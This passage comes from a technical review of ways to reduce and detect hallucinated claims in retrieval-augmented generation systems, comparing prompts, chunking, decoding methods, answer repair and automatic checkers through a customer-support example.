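None of these figures measures the effect of a citation instruction, because the researchers didn't compare answers with and without one. Seo and colleagues deliberately used a neutral prompt with no mention of citations. They found that the failure rate fell from about 35% to 28% as the number of citations per response rose, but the models that cite often may just be more reliable in general. The safest reason to ask for citations is that they show a reader or a program where to look, although they may also make users trust an answer more than it deserves.

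### A limit on length

Shorter answers have fewer chances to contain an error. If 1.5% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, cutting an answer from 18 claims to 6 would lower the chance of at least one error from about 24% to 9%. A length limit would help even more if it removed the least reliable claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) suggests it might, because a model may use its most reliable facts first and then have to fill the remaining space with less certain ones. Early mistakes may also lead to later ones.

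*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more complex methods do. But a difficult question could cause both the length and the error, in which case a word limit would shorten the wrong answer without correcting it. No one seems to have run a controlled test of a length limit in a prompt with retrieved passages yet.

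One of OpenAI's sample prompts sets a 400-word limit, which would not fix the Standard-plan answer because the error is in its only sentence. A much tighter limit might remove the storage allowance instead of the email support. Another sample prompt fits the problem better because it tells the model to use the minimum evidence it needs, cite it, "then stop". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* adds that GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default, so operators should reconsider old instructions to be brief.

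### The Standard-plan prompt before and after

The software company might have started with this prompt, followed by the passages:

> You are a helpful support assistant. Use the help pages below to give the customer a complete and friendly answer.

Nothing here rules out other sources, and "complete" invites the model to add what a plan usually includes. A revised version puts the passages first and the instructions after them:

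> Answer the customer's question from the help pages above. You may combine facts from them and do calculations, but don't add outside information. First copy the sentences that answer the question, word for word. Then write the answer, and name the page after each fact. If the pages don't answer part of the question, write "I couldn't find that in our help pages" for that part. Don't turn missing information into a yes or a no. Answer only what the customer asked, then stop.

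The intended answer is "The Standard plan includes 3 users (Plans page) and 50 GB of storage (Plans page)". The model should give the fixed phrase when asked how quickly support replies. Once a program has checked that the copied sentences occur in the passages, the company can remove them before the customer sees the reply.

This wording is an untested example. The company should add one instruction at a time and test each version on both questions the pages answer and questions they don't. Some instructions may prove unnecessary, and OpenAI advises against carrying over every rule from older prompts because extra rules can make answers mechanical.

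### Which explanation the results favour

The results fit the third explanation best. Qwen2.5 3B reported missing information more than twice as often when the prompt changed but the weights and retriever stayed the same. Training had left it able to decline but unlikely to do so. Llama's refusals in Fasolino's experiment also show that a model can store an answer and not use it.

Stored knowledge is harder to suppress in some models than in others. Walters and colleagues asked models to check outdated claims about athletes' clubs. When the models had to find the right page among search results, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims and Qwen3 8B accepted 16 of 49. With the page already in the prompt, Gemma accepted none, but Qwen still accepted 8. In a related test, the new club ranked above the old one in Qwen's upper layers until the last few, where the order reversed. The old club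 may have come from stored knowledge or from that test's prompt, which also named it as a fact.

Missing passages still account for many of the unanswered questions, because a model that follows the instruction must decline whenever the retriever fails. The evidence is weakest for unsupported additions to correct answers, such as the promise of email support. Hintsanen, Fasolino, and Thakur and colleagues scored whether a model answered and whether the answer was right, but not whether a right answer included unsupported additions. Permission to decline may help less with these additions, because the question has an answer and so gives the model no reason to decline.

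## What changes to the pipeline achieve

Operators can also change the steps around the model, from splitting the documents to handling the finished answer. These changes take more engineering than a new prompt and often require extra model calls, but most don't depend on the model following an instruction.

### Splitting the documents

Semantic splitting cuts a document where the topic changes instead of at a fixed length. On the help pages, it might keep the heading "Standard plan" together with the line about support.

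The evidence that this helps is thin. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani (2026) tested several splitting methods with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Splitting at sentence boundaries worked as well as semantic splitting for contexts of up to about 5,000 tokens, and took less computation. Overlap between chunks brought no measurable benefit, and it enlarges the index. With 600-token chunks and an overlap of 120, as in the legal study, a new chunk starts every 480 tokens, so the index holds about 25% more chunks than it would without overlap. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts*, Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer (2026) also found no advantage for a semantic method on academic theses, but they warn that their automatic faithfulness score had limited reliability.

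*Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a more favourable result from adapting the chunks to each question. Its method scored 0.87 on faithfulness, 8 to 17 points above the other methods, and took only 40 milliseconds longer than semantic splitting. But the test had 40 questions, so three or four answers could account for an 8-point difference.

Another option is to have a model compile the documents into a wiki in advance. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared this with ordinary retrieval on a small research collection. The sources did not support 7.1% of the wiki system's cited claims, compared with 12.1% for retrieval. If claims without a citation also count as unsupported, the wiki does worse, with 29.1% unsupported compared with 22.7% for retrieval.

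### Reranking and shortening the context

A reranker processes the question together with each candidate passage, scores the pair and keeps the highest-scoring passages, so it can remove irrelevant passages as well as reorder the rest. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also describes programs that compress passages to the parts relevant to the question. Compression saves tokens, but it could delete a qualifier such as "Premium plan only".

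Reranking can make retrieval worse. In *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering* (2025), a test on a maths textbook, the retriever put the right page first for 68.6% of questions. After GPT-4o mini reordered the top five pages, the share fell to 59.3%, and the model sometimes named pages that were not among the candidates. Even accurate relevance scores may not select the most useful text. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) points out that a relevant passage with vague wording can make the model less certain of its answer. "All paid plans come with customer support" would be such a passage.

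The simplest change is to send the model less text. Bennani found that answer quality fell once the context exceeded about 2,500 tokens, but the study measured quality as agreement with reference answers, not faithfulness.

The RIKER benchmark measures invention more directly. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) filled a database with made-up facts, then used templates to turn them into leases, sales reports and staff reviews. Because the database lists every fact, a program can score the answers without a human or a model as judge. Some questions are about people who appear in none of the documents, or about the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause, so any specific answer to them is invented.

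Roig concluded that most models invent more as the context grows, but in the study's own tables the rate rose between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens in only 4 of the 11 models tested at both lengths and fell in the other 7. The shortest test had only about 11 such questions, each asked eight times, which is too few for a reliable comparison. A larger follow-up in March 2026, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, supports Roig's conclusion. All 11 models it tested at both lengths invented more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. The table shows five of them, each at the sampling temperature (how randomly the model chooses words) that produced the fewest inventions.

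| Invented answers, by context length | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |

Qwen3 Next was the most striking exception in the earlier study, where its rate fell from 40.9% to 15.2%. The pattern is less uniform between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, where the rate rose in 19 of 26 models.

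RIKER puts whole collections into the prompt without a retriever, and its shortest context is several times longer than the 6,000 tokens in the legal study, so it doesn't show that cutting ten passages to five would help. It also doesn't separate the effect of length from that of the number of similar records, since the longer contexts held many more leases and reviews that a model could confuse. The follow-up does cast doubt on one common remedy, setting the temperature to zero, which gave the fewest inventions in only 42 of 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware.

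With a strong model and a short context, changes before generation may have little left to improve. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports average faithfulness above 0.96 for six different pipelines built around GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 also graded the answers and the comparison was not controlled. A score of 0.96 still leaves 4% of claims unsupported, so about a third of ten-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim if errors were independent.

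### Deciding whether to answer

A program can also stand between the model and the customer and withhold doubtful answers. The obvious rule is to decline whenever the context is insufficient (too incomplete for a definite answer), but models often answer correctly anyway. Joren and colleagues therefore combine sufficiency with the model's confidence, a method they call selective generation:

1. The model gives its two most likely answers, with a probability for each. The program keeps the likelier answer and its probability, c. With open models, the researchers instead sampled 20 answers and repeatedly asked the model whether they were correct.
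2. A smaller model labels the context. The label s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not.
3. A logistic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, turns c and s into one score.
4. The system gives the answer if the score reaches a threshold and declines otherwise.

Written as the estimated probability that the answer is right, the score has the form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·c + d·s))

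Suppose fitting gives a = −2, b = 3 and d = 1.5. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 then scores 0.87 if the context is sufficient and 0.60 if it isn't. With a threshold of 0.8, the system gives the answer only in the first case.

Raising the threshold makes the answers more accurate but reduces coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. The made-up figures below show this for a system that answers only the highest-scoring of 100 questions. A right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses k points.

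| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers given | Points with k = 1 | Points with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 21 | 79% | 58 | −5 |
| 90 | 77 | 13 | 86% | 64 | 25 |
| 70 | 65 | 5 | 93% | 60 | 45 |
| 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% | 36 | 30 |

If errors do little harm, the operator should have the system answer 90 questions. If each error carries a four-point penalty, 70 is better. Going down to 40 avoids three more errors but loses 27 right answers, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful.

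Joren and colleagues report that, for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, their method raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions the models answered. The baseline was a gate that uses confidence alone, so the gain comes from adding the sufficiency label. For Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, the gain exceeded 10% at the strictest thresholds. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same questions, it was over 5% at about 70% coverage.

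On Musique, whose questions require combining up to four facts, the label added nothing for Gemma. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low overall accuracy of 18.4% there. The labelling may also have contributed. Their small model could read only 1,600 tokens at a time, and they counted a context as sufficient only if at least one piece was sufficient alone. A context with the necessary facts split between two pieces would have been wrongly labelled insufficient.

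The gate adds at least one model call per question, and many more if it samples 20 answers. It also passes or blocks each answer as a whole. For "What does the Standard plan include?", the context is sufficient and the model is probably confident, so the gate passes the answer, including the claim about email support.

### Changing how the model chooses words

Other methods act while the model is writing. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs the model twice at every step, once with the passage and once with the question alone. It then favours words that the passage made more likely. If ℓ(y) is the log-probability of the next token y with the passage and ℓ₀(y) is the log-probability without it, the new score is:

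s(y) = ℓ(y) + γ(ℓ(y) − ℓ₀(y))

The strength γ is 0 for ordinary decoding. The next table shows the effect of γ = 1 on three made-up cases, each with only one alternative word.

| Next word | Probability with the passage | Probability without it | Probability after CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50", from the passage | 95% | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| "email", which the passage doesn't support | 50% | 80% | 20% |
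| A supported fact that the model already knew | 80% | 95% | 46% |

CAD makes "email" much less likely, as intended. But it also penalises the supported fact, because the model would have written that fact without the passage too. CAD can't use these probabilities alone to distinguish familiar words that the passage supports from those it doesn't.

*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) measured both effects on six open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. When the passage contradicted what the models had learned, CAD raised the average score by 7.8 points. On ordinary passages, it lowered the score by 2.1 points and made 7.1% of the previously correct answers wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered from the passage that the US hockey team won the Olympics in 1960, but with CAD it answered "not provided".

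Later methods adjust the strength at every step or apply the contrast only where they detect a conflict, as *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes. The method in *Two Views, Two Strengths* changes what the model compares. One alternative prompt keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it (D), and another keeps the instruction but contains an unrelated passage (E):

s(y) = ℓ(y) + γ_D(ℓ(y) − ℓ_D(y)) + γ_E(ℓ(y) − ℓ_E(y))

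The researchers set γ_D to 1 and γ_E to 0.5. They had found that changing the instruction matters mainly when the passage and the model's stored knowledge disagree, so a strong contrast between instructions does little harm to ordinary answers. The gain was 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, and the share of right answers that became wrong on ordinary passages fell to 3.7%. The method takes about three times as much computation. When the passage lacked the answer, the share of "unknown" replies rose from 44.1% to 50.0%, so the models still answered half of those questions.

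A method that needs less computation did better on the same tests. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets the model answer normally and keeps the answer if its words occur in the passage. Otherwise, it tries CAD and then a contrast with an instruction to ignore the passage, and returns the first new answer that occurs in the passage. It rejects a new answer that repeats the one the model gives without the passage if the passage favours a different answer. The method gained 12.5 points on contradictory passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, and used 1.71 times as many tokens as normal decoding. It turned 4 of 24,639 initially correct answers on ordinary passages into wrong ones.

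Word matching suits these tests because most answers are a name, a date or a choice from a list. A longer answer can be false even if every word in it appears in the passages, for instance if it gives the Premium plan's limits as the Standard plan's. All the decoding methods need the model's full next-token probabilities, so they work mainly with open models. The tests score conflicts and missing answers, but not details added to a correct answer.

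### Training for faithfulness

Training costs more at the start but adds nothing to the cost of each answer. Simply showing a model examples of declining to answer has worked poorly. When Joren and colleagues replaced some of the answers in their training data with "I don't know", the retrained models often gave more correct answers but still hallucinated more often than they declined. One Mistral model did decline more, but it gave fewer correct answers.

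Rewards have worked better. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained a medical model with a stricter reward that required a supporting citation for every claim. Teng also reduced unsupported claims by retraining a Llama model to receive evidence through a narrow channel. But both results come from open models of at most 14 billion parameters, and operators who rent a commercial model usually can't retrain it in these ways.

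### Repairing the finished answer

After the model answers, a checker can compare each claim with the context, and a program can then act on the claims that fail. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three ways of doing so on the RAGTruth collection. A detector first flagged 916 of 2,700 responses as suspicious. The researchers split these into 7,926 claims, and a checking model marked 3,014 of them as unsupported.

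The simplest repair deletes every marked claim. The next replaces each claim with a sentence or fragment from the source, or deletes it if it finds nothing suitable. The most elaborate has a model rewrite the claim. If the rewrite fails, it tries source text, and then deletes the claim if that fails too. Before accepting new text, the program checks it against the source and looks for names, dates or numbers that the source lacks.

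One summary said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source mentioned only the possible prison term. Deletion removed both claims, while rewriting kept the supported one: "She could face 15 years in prison". Replacement could go badly wrong, as when it swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambiance for a remark that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming".

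Three models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained a hallucination.

| | Delete | Replace with source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in hallucinated answers, judged by Qwen 2.5 32B | 39.2 points | 31.7 points | 28.4 points |
| Judged by Llama 3.1 70B | 26.1 points | 22.3 points | 20.9 points |
| Judged by Gemma 2 27B | 4.3 points | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Claims kept | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |

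Every repair reduced hallucinations according to all three judges, and deletion left the fewest. But the benefit of rewriting ranges from 1.5 to 28.4 points depending on the judge, so the experiment shows that the repairs help without giving a usable estimate of how much. Gemma's figures are small largely because it marked nearly everything as hallucinated, including 97.7% of the original answers in which human annotators had found no error, which left little room for its scores to improve. The other two judges were also far too strict, marking 74.4% and 78.4% of those answers as hallucinated. Qwen's large figures may be too favourable because the checking model was also Qwen 2.5 32B. Edits that removed what it flagged as a checker would also tend to lower the number of hallucinations it marked as a judge.

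Their agreement on the order is also less impressive than it looks, because a shorter answer gives any judge less to object to, and an empty one would score perfectly. Mulakkayala and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not measure whether the repaired answers were still complete, readable or useful.

The "rewrite" column also combines rewriting with other changes. Of the 3,014 marked claims, the program accepted rewrites for 913, used source text for 459 and deleted the remaining 1,642.

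Repair also changes sound answers. The detector wrongly flagged 176 responses that the annotators considered clean, and the program edited 83.5% of them. Where the researchers could match claims to the human annotations, only 40% of the claims that the checking model marked contained an annotated error. The detector also missed 203 faulty responses, which never reached the repair stage.

Most of the 916 responses were descriptions generated from data, and only 134 answered questions. Among those 134, the share that Qwen classified as hallucinated fell from 87.3% to 38.8% with deletion and to 53.0% with rewriting. Deletion seems well suited to the Standard-plan answer if the program treats email support as a separate claim. If it treats the whole sentence as one claim, it also deletes the information about 3 users and 50 GB.

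### When the system searches again

Many newer systems search several times, with the model writing each query based on what it has found so far. This can fill gaps that a single search leaves, but it can also carry an early error forward. *SoK*, a survey of such systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), explains that an invented claim in an intermediate step can become part of the next query. The retriever then returns passages that seem to confirm the claim, and the model becomes more confident in it.

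In the running example, the model might write after its first search that the Standard plan has email support, then search for "email support response time". The best match could be the Premium plan's page, which lists a response time of 24 hours. The final answer would then have a real source for the 24 hours, although it describes another plan. A reviewer who sees only the last set of passages would have trouble finding where the error began.

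Mishra and colleagues describe this mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* reports a result consistent with it. When the system split a question into parts and searched for each, its sources didn't support 32.0% of cited claims, compared with 12.1% for a single search. But splitting also produced many more claims, and the experiment didn't track whether one error led to another.

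The same study at first overstated the rate for a single search, at 34.1%, because the grading model was given only the beginning of long passages. With the full passages, the rate was 12.1%. Any added checking step therefore needs to include everything the answering model was given.

### Matching the change to the error

Most of these changes would not prevent the unsupported promise of email support. The retriever had already found the right passage, so better splitting or reranking would not help, and the gate approves the answer because the passage answers the main question. Checking individual claims can catch the promise, and training that penalises every unsupported claim can prevent it. If the help pages don't answer a question about response times, the gate is a better choice than repair, which could leave the customer with an empty or irrelevant reply. If the help pages do contain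 the answer but the retriever misses it, only a change to splitting or retrieval can produce a correct, supported reply.

The results partly support each explanation for hallucination, though for different errors. CAD improves answers by subtracting what the model would have output without the passage, which is good evidence that stored knowledge competes with the context, at least in models of up to 14 billion parameters. But suppressing that knowledge can also make answers worse. Elchafei and colleagues found that restricting models strictly to the passages made them do worse than having no retrieval in 30% of cases.

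The gate supports the view that training rewards answering. A model's stated confidence helps to predict which of its answers are wrong, so the model has some information about its own errors but answers anyway. RIKER also supports this view. With the same documents in the prompt and a context length of 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 invented answers to 1.2% of the questions about missing facts, while Llama 3.1 405B invented answers to 26.5%. Roig found that model family predicted these rates better than size did, and infers that resistance to inventing answers comes largely from training.

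RIKER also shows that missing passages don't fully explain why models invent answers. The answer was absent at every context length, yet the rate of invented answers changed with the length and differed widely between models.

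## The case for automatic checkers

A program has to find an unsupported detail before it can repair it. The operator already has everything needed to find such details, because the system assembled the context and can store it with the answer. A checker can then check every answer, including those that nobody complains about.

An automatic checker can compare an answer with its passages, which customers usually can't do because they don't see the passages. It can flag a claim before the company sends the answer, and the company can rerun the same check after every change to the prompt or the retriever. The cost is low. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about one US cent per answer for a checker built on GPT-4o mini, or roughly $1,040 for 100,000 answers.

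All of this depends on how accurate the checker is, as measured by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of its flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain an error, and a checker flags 120 answers, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 67% and its recall is 80%. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.73 here.

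### Splitting the answer into claims

RT4CHART works in four steps:

1. A model splits each sentence of the answer into claims. It doesn't see the context, so the passages can't influence how it words them.
2. A program cuts the context into overlapping windows of 25 sentences. The model compares every claim with every window and labels it entailed, contradicted or not in the context. If the labels differ between windows, "contradicted" overrides "entailed", which overrides "not in the context".
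3. The model checks each claim again against the whole context, because the evidence may be spread over several windows.
4. If any claim is contradicted or not in the context, the program flags the answer.

In the Standard plan example, the program labels the first two claims as entailed and gives the sentence from the help page as evidence. It labels the claim about email support as not in the context, gives no evidence for it, and flags the answer. Yu and colleagues use a similar example, in which an answer about a free trial ends by promising priority email support. That answer also says that verified new users can extend the trial once by seven days. No single window supports this claim, so only the third step labels it as entailed.

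Splitting raised recall on 408 answers and summaries from 63.0% to 71.8%, compared with asking the same model for the faulty words in a single prompt. Precision fell slightly, from 86.1% to 84.5%. Splitting helped more with locating the error, raising the F1 score for the marked words from 0.08 to 0.40.

The results also depend on the underlying model. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 on a larger test set, recall rose from 92.0% to 99.2% and precision fell from 78.1% to 66.3%. About a third of the flags were then false, up from about a fifth, though they describe performance as broadly stable.

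### Asking a general model

The simplest checker is a general model that is given the question, the passages and the answer, and prompted to judge whether the passages support everything in the answer. In the Standard plan example, it should reply that the passages don't mention email support. This checker needs no training, and the operator can switch to a better model when one appears.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested such a judge at Amazon on TRIVIA+, a set of human-labelled answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one carefully written prompt did slightly better than a model they had trained for the task. Claude's F1 score fell from 0.71 on contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and the other checkers' scores fell more. The legal study's 6,000-token contexts were several times longer than 5,000 characters.

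Newer judges seem much better. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one annotator found 46 unsupported claims in a sample of 101 from AI search. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of them and GPT-5.2 missed one, with three to five false alarms each. The sample probably makes both models look better than they are, because the researchers balanced it using Gemini's verdicts. Supported verdicts are likely to be more common in ordinary use, so any errors among them would matter more. A second annotator, who labelled different claims, was more lenient and accepted 12 that GPT-5.2 had flagged as unsupported.

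An automatic judge can match the average human score and still disagree with people about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), human raters and GPT-5.4 both scored a campus policy assistant's answers for support from 0 to 2. The averages were almost identical, at 1.63 for the humans and 1.67 for the model, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.40. Such a judge may be good enough to compare two versions of a system, but less reliable for choosing which answers to withhold.

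### Training a model to mark the faulty words

A trained checker learns from answers in which people have marked the errors. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 15,000 RAGTruth answers. The model reads the question, passages and answer, reasons step by step, and lists the faulty words. For the Standard plan, it should return "email support within 24 hours".

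The training reward measures how closely the text the small model marks as an error matches the text annotators marked, character by character. If the model marks only "email support", all 13 characters are correct, so precision is 100%, but the full error has 29 characters, so recall is 45%. When a training attempt scored badly, a larger model often pointed out the faulty reasoning step and asked a guiding question without revealing the answer, and the small model tried again. After training, the small model works without the larger one.

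On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the checker found 61.6% of the faulty text, and 66.4% of the text it marked was faulty. A prompted GPT-5 found more of the faulty text (71.8%), but only 32.1% of what it marked was faulty. Dong and colleagues also found that many of the hardest cases were answers with exactly one faulty stretch of text. The Standard-plan answer has just one, as did most of the faulty answers in the legal study.

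### Removing the context

The fourth kind of checker compares a model's probabilities for a finished answer with and without the context, instead of asking a model for a verdict. Context-aware decoding makes the same comparison while generating an answer. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, expects a sentence that comes from the passages to become much less likely without them, and the probability of one that comes from stored knowledge to change little. The model used to compute these probabilities can be different from the one that wrote the answer.

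Let q be the question, c the context, yₜ a token in the sentence, hₜ everything before that token in the answer, and n the number of tokens in the sentence. The score is the average change in log-probability:

G = (1/n) Σ [log p(yₜ | q, c, hₜ) − log p(yₜ | q, hₜ)]

The program flags the sentence if G is below a threshold. With the made-up probabilities from the context-aware decoding example, the token "50" has a probability of 95% with the passage and 10% without it, so it contributes log(0.95/0.10) = 2.25. The invented "email" has probabilities of 50% and 80%, which gives −0.47. But a supported fact that the model already knew, with probabilities of 80% and 95%, gives −0.17, so it looks almost as suspicious as "email".

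The unsupported promise of email support in the Standard-plan answer may also be hard to detect, because it shares a sentence with two supported facts. If half the tokens score like "50" and half like "email", the sentence averages 0.89 and the threshold may not flag it. Bouke found that scoring sentences works better than scoring whole answers. Scoring individual claims might work better still, but Bouke didn't test this.

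Bouke compared the method with trained checkers on the same sentences. The table gives the AUC, this time for single sentences instead of whole answers.

| | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the context, no training | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| The same with extra measurements and a small trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| AlignScore, a trained checker | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
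| MiniCheck, a trained checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| A 14-billion-parameter model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The untrained method scored below both trained checkers on all three sets, and the judge scored highest. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the version with a classifier reached 0.800, but that part contained only 55 unsupported sentences. Bouke doesn't report precision or recall.

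The main attraction of removing the context is that it takes little computation. With a small model, it uses about 429 billion operations per sentence, a forty-seventh of what the judge uses, and its AUC on RAGTruth is 0.717. But MiniCheck uses only 717 billion and is far more accurate. Removing the context is therefore mainly worth considering where no suitable trained checker exists, for instance in a language other than English, although Bouke tested it only in English.

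### Precision and recall on question answering

Published averages often mix question answering with easier tasks. For example, SOPO's average precision of 88.0% and recall of 81.9% include descriptions generated from structured data, where it scores about 92% on both. The next table covers only question answering and scores each answer as a whole. Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART, Chen and colleagues tested the Claude judge, and Dong and colleagues reported the other figures. LettuceDetect is another trained checker, and TruLens is a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems.

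| Checker | Test answers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | RAGTruth, new labels | 73.5% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | RAGTruth, original labels | 48.2% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | TRIVIA+ | 60.1% | 82.1% |
| SOPO | RAGTruth, original labels | 78.8% | 67.5% |
| LettuceDetect (large version) | RAGTruth, original labels | 65.9% | 75.0% |
| TruLens | RAGTruth, original labels | 22.8% | 92.5% |

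On the original RAGTruth labels, the Claude judge found most of the faulty answers, but about half of its flags were false. SOPO's flags were right about four times in five, but it missed a third of the faulty answers. Its elaborate training brought no clear gain, since the same small model trained only on marked examples had almost the same F1 score, with a precision of 69.5% and a recall of 76.9%. The best figures in Dong and colleagues' comparison are a precision of 88.4% and a recall of 91.9% for Grounded in Context, as reported by its developers.

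Precision also depends on how common errors are. About 18% of the RAGTruth test answers were faulty, judging by the accuracy figures Chen and colleagues report. At that rate, SOPO's results imply that it wrongly flags about 4% of sound answers. If a company ran SOPO on a better system, with errors in 40 of every 1,000 answers, it would correctly flag 27 of the faulty answers and wrongly flag about 38 of the 960 sound ones. Its precision would fall from 79% to about 41%. The company could correct its estimate of the overall error rate by checking a sample by hand, but it would still have to sort the true flags from the false ones.

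### Disputed labels

These figures are only as accurate as the human labels they are based on. Yu and colleagues compared RAGTruth's labels with a model's verdicts and reviewed the 1,546 cases where the two differed. After the review, they counted 1.68 times as many faulty answers as before. In one case the original labels had missed, an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer being checked gave "100 passengers and 5 crew".

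The new labels change how well a checker scores. On the original labels for all three RAGTruth tasks, the large version of LettuceDetect has a precision of 80.4% and a recall of 78.1%. On the new labels, Yu and colleagues measured a precision of 90.7% and a recall of 54.5%. They don't specify which version they ran, but the smaller one scores within four points of the larger on the original labels. Many of the checker's apparent false alarms were probably real errors, and it had missed many other errors that the first annotators also missed.

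The new labels may have their own bias towards errors that a model-based checker detects, because a model chose which cases to review and the reviewers were developers of RT4CHART. Yu and colleagues inspected 70 of the unreviewed cases and judged over 98% of them correct.

Labelling such answers is hard even for trained people. In Chen and colleagues' project, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Using a model to write the labels is cheaper but can be very misleading. One version of their judge had an F1 score of 0.93 against model-written labels but only 0.69 against human ones.

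Some disagreement comes from the question the checker is given. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied 900 answers to general questions, produced without retrieval. They wanted to find false statements, but prompts that asked whether a short reference answer supported everything also flagged true additions. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking about factual correctness instead brought the judge's labels closer to the human ones. A RAG operator can make the opposite mistake by asking whether the answer is correct. The judge may then accept the claim that the company offers email support because it is true, even if the retrieved text doesn't support it.

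### Inferences and small talk

Some claims are reasonable even though the passages don't state them. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give the example of an article saying that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963. A summary said that he won the Masters Tournament, which follows only if the reader knows that the winner gets a green jacket. They put such sentences in a separate class, for sentences that the document implies only when combined with outside knowledge.

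About 9% of the sentences in their collection of summaries fell into this class. On the help pages, "50 GB is enough for about 10,000 photos" would belong to it, because the reader needs to know the size of a typical photo. Only a strict checker would flag this sentence, so the company has to decide how strict its checker should be. The promise of email support falls outside this class, because general knowledge about software plans doesn't establish what this plan includes.

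Automatic checkers can also flag sound claims that combine several passages in new words. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, examines a small sample of 25 claims from one system that an automatic check had marked as unsupported. It classifies around 60% as sound combinations worded too differently from the source, and the other 40% as hallucinations. RT4CHART can also miss errors, such as a change in certainty when the source says that something may happen and the answer says that it will.

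Customer-service answers also contain sentences with nothing to verify, such as "I can help with that". The retrieved passages don't support such sentences, so a checker with only the labels "supported" and "unsupported" may flag them. *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild* (Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in conversations from a bank, a credit union, a telecom provider and a financial software company. About half of the 1,575 labelled sentences had no checkable content.

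Zimmerman and colleagues therefore used two small models in sequence. The first removed sentences without checkable content, and the second compared the rest with the retrieved articles. A single model with three labels did worse because it confused small talk with unsupported claims. The two models together reached an F1 score of 0.85 on unsupported sentences, compared with 0.60 for a prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the four companies were using at the time. The margin could be quite different with current models, but checkers still have to handle the small talk in support chats.

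### A company's own data

A checker that does well on public test data may do worse on a company's own conversations. One ready-made model in the 2024 study had an F1 score of 0.97 on the credit union's data and 0.55 on the software company's. Part of this difference is chance, because the credit union's test set had only about 16 unsupported sentences. Each company's best results came from checkers trained partly on its own conversations, and about 50 conversations per company were enough to help.

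*RAGognizer* (2026) also reports that LettuceDetect and similar checkers do well on the type of data they were trained on and worse on other types. Xiong and colleagues found that their detector generalized better after training on the varied tasks in RAGTruth than on narrower collections. SOPO was right 69.8% of the time on HaluEval, a test set it had not trained on. A company should therefore test a checker on a few hundred of its own labelled answers before relying on any published figure.

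### When the context is wrong

The most serious weakness of automatic checkers is that they check an answer only against the context, and more training would not fix this. If the help page still lists a limit of "3 users" after the company has cut it to two, every kind of checker will pass an answer that repeats the page.

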